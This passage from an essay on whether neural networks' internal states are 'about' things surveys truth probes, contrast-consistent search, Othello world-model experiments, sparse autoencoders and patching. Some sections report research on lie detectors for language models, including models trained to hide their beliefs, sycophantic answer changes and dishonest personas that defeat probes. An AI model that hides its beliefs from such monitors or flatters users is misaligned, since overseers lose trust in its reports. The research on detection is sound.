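That last remark is true but does not help him. Whatever explains a fire is enough to have caused it, but an investigator who blames the wiring still has to show that the wiring explains the fire. Mendelovici makes essentially this point in the discussion below the post. She adds that features such as the possibility of error can occur without the aboutness that people notice. For example, a fuel gauge stuck on "full" can be wrong about the tank without having any thoughts about fuel.

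Piccinini's stronger argument is that conscious thoughts and unconscious states have important features in common. Both guide behaviour, and both can misrepresent or concern things that do not exist. Explaining these features therefore explains something about conscious thoughts too. He concedes that a full account of conscious intentionality will have to involve consciousness, and Mendelovici agrees that naturalistic theories are the best way to understand the representations posited by cognitive science. They still disagree about whether conscious thoughts have a further feature, entirely different from tracking and functional role, that people pick out when they wonder how they can think about something.

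Lewis's method cannot settle this by itself. One could add a fourth clause to the toy theory, that b is the state Ava notices when she attends to her thought that it is raining. If a single brain state satisfied all four clauses, the state she notices would also be the one that makes her fetch an umbrella. But a state can have several properties, and the one she notices might not be the one that explains her behaviour.

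A better argument for identifying the two properties would show that differences in tracking and causal role explain the differences people notice between their thoughts, including the difference between seeing red and seeing green. The objection that researchers have changed the subject would then no longer apply, and a network that met the relevant conditions would have aboutness in Mendelovici's sense. The objection does not rule out such an argument, but it does apply to researchers who go from "this direction satisfies Harding's conditions" to "this direction is about truth in the way that Ava's thought is" without giving one.

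## Evidence from labelled examples: probes and concept directions

A researcher who trains a truth probe gives an ostensive definition from outside the network. She records the network's activations on true sentences as positive examples and false sentences as negative ones, then uses "the truth direction" to refer to whatever direction separates the two groups. Mendelovici's readers have to find their examples in their own minds, but this researcher can label her sentences by checking an atlas, so neither she nor the network has to introspect.

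Her definition is also narrower than Mendelovici's. It picks out a direction in one layer of one network, and she hopes the content of that direction is truth. Evidence from probes therefore bears on what a particular state is about, not on what "aboutness" refers to.

### Two ways to compute a direction

Poulis and colleagues used a *logistic probe*. They first subtracted the average activation vector, μ, from each vector h. The probe then computes the probability that a sentence is true:

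p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 3 becomes about 0.95. Training adjusts w in small steps so that the probe gives higher probabilities to the correct labels, and the final w is the truth direction. The researchers trained the probe on 1,116 simple sentences about cities and tested it on another 478.

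A *difference-of-means direction* needs no step-by-step training. The researcher averages the activations for the true sentences, averages those for the false ones, and subtracts:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared how well both methods carried over to new kinds of sentence, then chose a logistic probe for their main experiments.

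Been Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors* for image classifiers in 2018, using much the same procedure. To find a vector for stripes, researchers collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets, and take the direction at right angles to the boundary. The random pictures may differ from the striped ones in more than stripes. If most of the striped pictures show animals and most of the random ones don't, the vector may partly track animals.

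*Contrast pairs* are a more careful choice. Each pair consists of two inputs that are as similar as possible, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Both inputs have the same topic, so the topic cannot explain the difference between their activations.

Some researchers have tried using only a single pair of examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested several probes, including one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that is made by asking a model "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracting the activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes". The answers differ in whether the model admits to deceiving anyone, but they are also different words, and a model may be much more likely to give one than the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues decided from experimental results to count a resemblance to "Yes" as a sign of honesty,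 which is the reverse of what one would expect. The pair did not settle even which end of the direction stood for honesty, so it is very weak evidence of what the direction represents.

### Truth and popularity

A probe can classify every training sentence correctly and still respond more to how widely a sentence is believed than to whether it is true. Suppose a network's activations have only two entries, one for truth and one for how widely people believe the sentence. The true training sentences, which are familiar facts, lie at (1, 3). The false ones, which hardly anyone believes, lie at (−1, −3). The difference of means is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6), so the probe's score is 2 × truth + 6 × belief.

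| Sentence | Activations | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar truth: Paris is in France | (1, 3) | 20 | True |
| Obvious falsehood: Paris is in Australia | (−1, −3) | −20 | False |
| Popular falsehood: Sydney is the capital of Australia | (−1, 3) | 16 | True (wrong) |
| Obscure truth: Reno is further west than Los Angeles | (1, −3) | −16 | False (wrong) |

The calculation is correct, and more sentences of the same kind would not help, because ten thousand familiar truths and obvious falsehoods at the same two points would have the same means. A logistic probe trained from w = 0 would make the same errors, because its weights would also move along the line through (1, 3).

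This is a numerical example of the qua problem. The positive examples are all both true and widely believed, so the labels do not determine which property the researcher means. Any direction (a, b) with a + 3b > 0 separates the training sentences perfectly, including (1, 0), which is pure truth, and (0, 1), which is pure popularity. The difference of means combines truth and popularity, and it gives popularity more weight only because the two groups of sentences lie further apart on that axis.

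The network in the example has a perfect truth axis throughout, so a probe's failure on new cases doesn't show that the network fails to represent truth. The researcher may have picked out something else.

### Early warnings: memorised labels and the word "not"

Kripke's speaker may find that his sample of gold is a mixture, but training a probe rarely exposes a problem so clearly. Poulis and colleagues had 1,116 training sentences and vectors with 4,096 entries, so a linear probe could probably fit almost any labelling of those sentences, including a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on sentences they held back from training, but this check is weaker than it looks if the test sentences share something that the probe has memorised.

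In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the problem. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They also invented a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary received one of 45 tags at random and kept it in every sentence. "Dog", for instance, might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by learning which tag goes with each word.

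A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, in which the tags were arbitrary. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's *selectivity*. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real task was poor evidence that ELMo's activations encoded grammar, because it could learn arbitrary tags almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6 per cent but barely changed the real score, which was 97.2 per cent.

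*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions how to interpret these scores. It tested a probe that reached 74.48 per cent on a control task of this kind, which would have made the probe the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that a probe's success with random tags comes from the probe alone. But if the activations make it easy to tell which word is present, they help with any task that assigns tags word by word, so low selectivity may partly reflect the activations.

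Researchers still use controls of this sort. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover an answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The original probes outperformed these controls in all 50 comparisons at the layers the researchers focused on.

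Control tasks can show that a probe relies on more than its own capacity to memorise, but not which of several properties in the activations it relies on. The popularity axis in the example exists in the network, so a probe that followed it would do far better than one trained on random labels.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, looked for rival properties of this kind by testing probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for the model LLaMA 30b. At the model's last layer, probes trained on other topics classified 82.6 per cent of plain scientific statements correctly but only 40.8 per cent of negated ones, where guessing would have got about half right. When they added the plain scientific statements and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set, the score on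 negated scientific statements rose only to 52.6 per cent.

In *Truth is universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues explained this failure by separating two directions. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. If the training set contains no negations, p is always 1, so t and t × p are equal for every example. But for "The city of Paris is not in Australia", t is 1 and t × p is −1. A probe that followed t × p would therefore label negated sentences backwards, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did. The classifier in *Truth is universal* used both directions and distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy.

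Poulis and colleagues later found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7, the t × p direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the t direction for about 10 per cent. The two were roughly equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and t dominated in the middle layers. Negation was therefore a confound that researchers could identify and largely remove, at least for simple facts.

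### Searching for belief without labels

Researchers can label only sentences whose truth they already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which was designed to work also on questions people cannot answer and on models that have learned to repeat human mistakes. Because CCS needs no labels, it is closer to Lewis's way of defining terms than to pointing. It searches for whatever plays one part of the role of belief, assigning opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

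The method starts with contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals?" answered with "Yes" and with "No". From each "Yes" vector the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" vectors, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Let p⁺ be the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ its probability that the "No" version is true. Training reduces the average of this loss over all questions:

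L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand part is the *consistency* term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by answering 0.5 every time, so the right-hand part, the *confidence* term, penalises a pair unless one of its probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which contradict each other, give 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

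The loss doesn't determine which verdict means "true", since reversing every verdict leaves it almost unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better one. On that basis, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy over ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When they began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82 per cent. CCS seemed to have found something that the model represented even while giving wrong answers.

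Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, we can define h as 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h then has zero loss. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 because one of the two numbers is always zero. For example, a probe for whether the question has an even number of words would have a perfect loss, but we could learn nothing about cats from it.

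The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could compute every such feature or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla-70B. Each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With these words added, the label-free methods were no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Two simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting values.

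In a more realistic version, the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods' predictions followed Alice's opinion and depended little on the review. The direction they found might represent what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it might only register whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. The direction therefore has more than one possible content, even though the researchers planted the distraction themselves.

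Alice's opinion was less obvious in another experiment. The prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, and it ended before her last answer. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give about companies, while doing well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues expect similar trouble for any method that adds further consistency requirements, because the beliefs of a character the model simulates can be just as consistent as the model's own. Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments because their labels were based on the reviews.

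Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations. Accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest possible score when researchers report the better of the two readings. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect "not", even though the researchers had subtracted the averages to prevent this.

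They argue that coherence could not isolate truth in any case, because properties such as "true and commonly believed" and "believed by most people" would also pass. The second example is better. An obscure truth and its negation both lack the first property, so a probe that tracked it would violate consistency. Popular opinion is harder to exclude, since people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair CCS, accepts that the most salient feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge.

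### How truth probes generalise now

Most recent work has returned to labelled examples, using many more kinds of them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes carried over well across logical transformations and question-answering tasks, and used them to filter out unreliable answers. Ying and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of sentence: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

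The same probes did little better than guessing on two further tests. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to speak as a dishonest person, so true statements went against the instruction. Ying and colleagues measured performance by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false example above every true one. Their probes scored about 0.55 on these tests.

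A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that a probe trained on one domain may miss them, as in the two-axis example. This is a fair objection to treating failed transfer as proof that the network has only separate, local notions of truth. It is weaker as evidence about content, because no domain was held out to test whether the probe works on unfamiliar material.

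Their results also cast doubt on the idea of a single truth direction. They found a general direction, removed it from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Each of the first five directions, all at right angles to one another, separated true from false sentences across the domains. They also found directions that worked in one domain but performed close to chance in the others. The labelled sentences therefore pick out a family of directions, some more general than others.

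Poulis and colleagues found that probes can also fail when sentences get harder. A probe trained on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained directly on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did carry information about which sentences were true. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" first also changed the direction for simple facts, making it almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question. Perhaps the model then represents the answer it is about to give, which is not quite the same as whether the sentence is true.

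Von Klinski and colleagues ran the most direct tests of rival contents. They gave three models 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked questions on which the persona's beliefs conflict with the facts. In the harder version, they placed both the persona's answer and the model's ordinary, correct answer after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the prompt. In three further tests, they set truth against a single rival. When the rival was obeying instructions, for example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to score the correct but wrongly bracketed "(13)" above "[11]".

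These are some of the AUROC scores that von Klinski and colleagues report for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training examples | Same persona prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona's belief | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts, in chat form | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| One pair: "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
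| Plain and negated facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The low scores in the last column are far below chance. The first three probes consistently ranked a wrong answer that followed the formatting instruction above a right answer that broke it. In chat training, honest answers usually also follow instructions, so the examples had not separated honesty from instruction-following.

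Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the bottom row themselves. They added questions for which the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was correct. The probe passes the three tests of single rivals, which is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because they chose the training examples to break those links. Its score with the persona prompts is more informative because its training set contained no personas.

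*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence against another rival. A probe that separated falsehoods people of an earlier era believed from falsehoods they did not believe had a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that the truth probe was not simply measuring whether a claim had once been believed. But right angles can mislead. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two directions predicts only moderately well how a probe will transfer (R² = 0.56). They predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) with a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary:

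cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Two directions may rank the sentences in much the same way and still look unrelated, because they differ in thousands of entries where the activations hardly change from one sentence to the next.

Probes have also done badly on models that researchers trained to hide what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities had worked when a prompt told a model to lie, but they performed much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning did best, though partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

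### What better-chosen examples can repair

Better examples repair the two-axis probe. If the training set also includes the popular falsehood and the obscure truth, in equal numbers with the others, the true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). The popular falsehood then scores −2 and the obscure truth scores 2, and the probe classifies all four kinds of sentence correctly. Researchers made this kind of repair when they added negated sentences, and von Klinski and colleagues made it for obedience. It works whenever someone has thought of the rival and can find correctly labelled sentences that separate it from truth.

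But suppose the activations have a third entry for whether experts accept a sentence, and it is 3 for every true sentence in the enlarged set and −3 for every false one. The direction becomes (2, 0, 6). A truth that experts reject would score 2 − 18 = −16, so the probe would again misclassify a true sentence, this time because of expert acceptance. In practice, nobody has a full list of the properties that activations encode. On the newer model Gemma 4, the probe built on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests of single rivals but scored 0.171 with the persona prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that it probably follows another, unidentified property.

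Some rivals are hard to separate from truth even once they have been named, because researchers have to label the examples. Nobody can knowingly include a truth that all the experts reject, since anyone who relies on the experts will label it false. Levinstein and Herrmann stress that a probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only if the labels are right. One of the data sets they used labels as true the claim that humans have five senses, which is a popular simplification. A probe that followed common belief would score better on that sentence than one that followed the truth.

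Arithmetic partly avoids this problem, because a researcher can work out a sum without asking what anyone believes. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and at layer 25 it scored 0.96 on average on simple facts about cities. That is hard to explain if the direction tracks popularity, although many small sums appear in models' training text. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred poorly, so the evidence doesn't yet extend to calculations that people are unlikely to have published.

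Another rival reading, that a direction tracks what the model says by default rather than what is true, is easier to test than past work has made it. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says consistently when it has no reason to lie. Because they wanted to detect lies about things the model knows, they reasonably discarded every question on which the default answer was false. As a result, "true" and "what this model says by default" have the same labels throughout their persona test, and even a perfect score could not distinguish them. Questions that a model reliably gets wrong would separate the two. If a direction followed the model's errors on those questions, that would favour interpreting it as the model's belief over interpreting it as truth as such.

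No choice of examples can show that the network uses what the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs. The uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts, so we can find out what he believes by looking at how he invests.

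## Evidence from changing a network's internal states

Researchers can often read information from a network that makes no use of it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read positions in the board game Othello from the activations of a network whose only input was a list of moves. They also trained probes on a copy of the network with random weights. These probes misread only 25 to 29 per cent of squares, whereas calling every square empty would have misread about 47 per cent. The random weights preserved some information about the moves that a probe could pick up, yet the random copy's top-ranked next move was illegal in 93 per cent of cases.

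Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the state that carries it and checking whether the output changes to match. Harding's use condition and Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard both require this kind of test. The test needs no report from the network, but it measures only causal role, which may or may not be part of the aboutness people notice in themselves.

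### Patching and steering

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, discuss sentences such as "The key next to the counter", which a language model should continue with "is", and "The keys next to the counter", which it should continue with "are". *Activation patching* copies activations from one such run into another:

1. Run the network on the source sentence, "The keys next to the counter", and save the activation vector at a chosen word and layer.
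2. Run it on the base sentence, "The key next to the counter", as far as the same point.
3. Put the saved vector in place of the new one and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Check whether the predicted verb has changed from "is" to "are".

If the verb changes, something in the vector affects it. But the vector carries a great deal besides grammatical number, so researchers often copy only the part that lies along one direction v. If v has length 1, the patched vector is:

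h′ = h(base) + [v · (h(source) − h(base))] v

*Steering* needs no source sentence. The researcher chooses a number α and adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

Patching a whole vector inserts values that the network computed for a real sentence. Steering with a large α can create activations that no sentence would produce, and the network's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

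Probes connect an internal state with the inputs that produce it, while interventions test its effects. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark responded to Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism of truth probes in 2024 by intervening on the truth-related components they had found, to check that these affected the model's outputs appropriately.

### A board inside a network that only saw moves

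The Othello experiments are among the clearest examples because the correct answer is always known. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the positions and colours of the discs.

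Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers and 512 activations per move, and nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. After it had trained on 20 million randomly generated legal games, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

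Linear probes used to read the board from this network got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form, then tested whether it used this representation.

To change the disc on square E6 from white to black, for example, the researchers adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as black. The next layer partly undid the change because it also used activations they had not edited, so they repeated the adjustment at every later layer before looking at the predicted moves.

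The error count for each position is the number of moves wrongly included in or left out of the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the unedited predictions were scored against the edited board. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, the corresponding averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Because these boards are impossible in legal play, the edit cannot have worked on them by switching the network to another game it had memorized.

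Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to see which affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it was predicting the moves of players trying to win.

### Whose labels fit the network

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called black discs "mine" and white discs "yours" on odd-numbered moves, and reversed these labels on even-numbered moves. A linear probe classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. With the labels "black" and "white", linear probes had reached only 75.0 per cent and nonlinear ones 98.7 per cent.

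A single square shows why the labels make such a difference. Suppose one activation, a, is 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and another, s, is 1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones. The disc on the square stays the same from move 21 to move 22:

| Disc | Move | Relative label | (a, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 21 | Mine | (1, 1) |
| Black | 22 | Yours | (−1, −1) |
| White | 21 | Yours | (−1, 1) |
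| White | 22 | Mine | (1, −1) |

A probe for "mine" only has to read a. But the two black cases average (0, 0), and so do the two white ones, so the difference of means is zero and no straight line separates the colours. The colour depends on the product a × s, which only a nonlinear probe can compute. A similar product made truth probes fail on negated sentences. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to the observed 75 per cent.

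Nanda and colleagues then steered the network by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square at each layer. When they flipped a disc, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, slightly fewer than with the earlier, more complicated method. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02. Without an edit, it was about 2.7 in both cases.

Nanda and colleagues describe the original labelling as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People naturally describe a board in black and white, because discs keep their colour when the turn passes. But the rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves can use one procedure for both if it represents which discs belong to the player to move. The researchers chose which labels to try, but whether a set of labels fits a simple direction depends on the network, and only one set did.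 Steering along a single "mine" direction changes a disc to black on odd moves and to white on even ones, so "black" would be a poor description of what the direction does.

"Mine" could also mislead by suggesting a player with a point of view. The network predicts moves for both sides, and the experiment does not show that it takes either side to be itself. "Belongs to the side to move" describes the same finding without that suggestion.

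An internal state may not always have a best label. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. One could describe the neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Any change to the neuron changes both quantities, so intervening on it could not show which description is better.

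The board representation doesn't seem to be limited to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board without labels, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

### Catching a network in a mistake

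A state that represents something should also be able to misrepresent it. The edited boards already show a kind of error, because the list of moves puts a white disc on E6 while the network's state and predictions fit a black one. But the experimenters caused that error, so finding and then correcting a mistake the network made by itself would be more convincing.

Late games are a good place to look. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end, and that the network often settled on legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. They could not tell whether it struggled to work out the board or simply did not need to. Even so, editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average compared with 1.988 without an edit. A test for misrepresentation could run as follows:

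1. Collect late positions in which the probe confidently reads a square as "mine" although it is "yours", and in which this difference affects which moves are legal.
2. Check whether the network's illegal choices in these positions would have been legal on the board as the probe reads it.
3. Where they would have been, steer that square towards "yours" and see whether the illegal move disappears.
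4. As controls, make a change of the same size to a square that has no bearing on the move, and another in a random direction.

If the network's moves fit the real board and not the misread one, the probe was probably wrong, not the network. If the moves fit the misread board, and only the right correction repairs them, then the later layers were treating the square as "mine" when it wasn't. Illegal moves are rare, but Li and colleagues held out almost 3.8 million games. At nearly 60 moves a game and an error rate of 0.01 per cent, the network would choose more than 20,000 illegal moves.

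Replacing the state with "yours" makes the network play better, which is puzzling if the original state was accurate. This is a difficulty for anyone who claims that the state was accurate because its content was really "mine, or yours in one of these confusing positions". Someone could make the same kind of claim about the frog that snaps at a pellet.

### Features found first and named afterwards

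The Othello researchers began with labels and looked for activations to match them. A *sparse autoencoder* works in the opposite order. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of a larger one from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

f = ReLU(Wh + b), and h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here W and b are learned numbers, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each d is a direction in the larger network's activation space. Training reduces the sum of the error in rebuilding h and a penalty that grows with the values in f. The penalty keeps most features at zero. No one specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, classifies the learned features as linear features.

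To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model suggests what the passages have in common. This reverses ostension, because the autoencoder selects the samples before anyone has in mind what they are samples of.

The qua problem therefore comes back. Suppose the twenty passages that activate a feature most strongly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature might respond to that bridge, to landmarks in San Francisco, or to the style of travel guides. If it is also weakly active on a thousand other passages, and only a hundred of them mention the bridge, the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the strongest examples but few of the others. A fair test would give someone only the name and ask them to predict which new passages activate the feature.

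Even a name that passed this test would describe only what turns the feature on. To predict the model's behaviour, the name must also fit what happens when researchers turn the feature up or down. Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that an autoencoder might merge a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that affects outputs. A name based on the inputs would then lead researchers to predict the wrong effects. They compare this to *feature absorption*, in which a feature that seems to stand for a general property stays inactive on some clear instances because a more specific feature activates instead.

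The features also appear to depend on the researchers' choices. In *feature splitting*, changing an autoencoder's settings changes how many features it divides the activations into. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results, but argue that this is a problem only for those who assume that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. The argument is reasonable if the different sets of features lead to compatible predictions. But if a feature named "deception" appears at one setting and splits into unrelated pieces at another, it would be risky to say that the network represents deception.

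### An illusion in patching

Patching along a single direction can change a network's output as a researcher expects, even though the network never uses that direction to represent the property being studied. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the patch may instead activate a dormant pathway.

Suppose the activations at one place in the network have two entries, (u, d). The entry u is 1 for "keys" and −1 for "key", but later layers ignore it. A positive d would make those layers predict "are", but d is 0 for both sentences because the network computes the verb elsewhere. The base vector is (−1, 0) and the source vector is (1, 0).

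We now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the vectors is (2, 0), and its component along v is √2. Adding √2 × v = (1, 1) to the base gives (0, 1), which raises d from 0 to 1, so the network predicts "are". The entry d is the same in both sentences, yet this result makes it look as if v carries grammatical number. Copying the whole vector reveals the problem, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves d at 0 and the verb unchanged.

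Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that a direction can be genuine even if later layers ignore part of it. Suppose the base vector had been (−1, −1) and the source vector (1, 1). The network would then encode number along the diagonal, and patching along it would give (1, 1), the vector that the source sentence produces. The direction would be genuine even though later layers ignore the entry u. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching, and they examine what further evidence would show that a direction is genuine. In these small examples, it is enough to check whether the entry that later layers use already differs between the two sentences.

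### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* extends patching to a whole algorithm. Sutter, Yao and colleagues give the example of adding two-digit numbers. One possible algorithm adds the units, records whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens. If the carry recorded for 27 + 64 is replaced with the value recorded for 18 + 11, which has no carry, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91. Under causal abstraction, a network implements this algorithm if copying some part of its activations from 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 has the same effect, and likewise for every other pair of sums.

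The relevant part may not be a single neuron, so researchers train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap a coordinate, convert the result back into activations and run the remaining layers. The usual score is the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the alignment map is unrestricted. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, that for any given output, each layer has some activations that would produce it, and that the network can do the task. Any algorithm that fits the order of the network's layers then matches the network perfectly under some map. Roughly, a map that can tell every input apart can work like a huge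 lookup table, converting each swapped vector into activations that produce the required answer.

The experiments also matched algorithms to networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a powerful nonlinear map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100 per cent of swaps. The match provides no information about the models, just as a codebook that turns random letters into *Hamlet* is no evidence that the letters contained the play.

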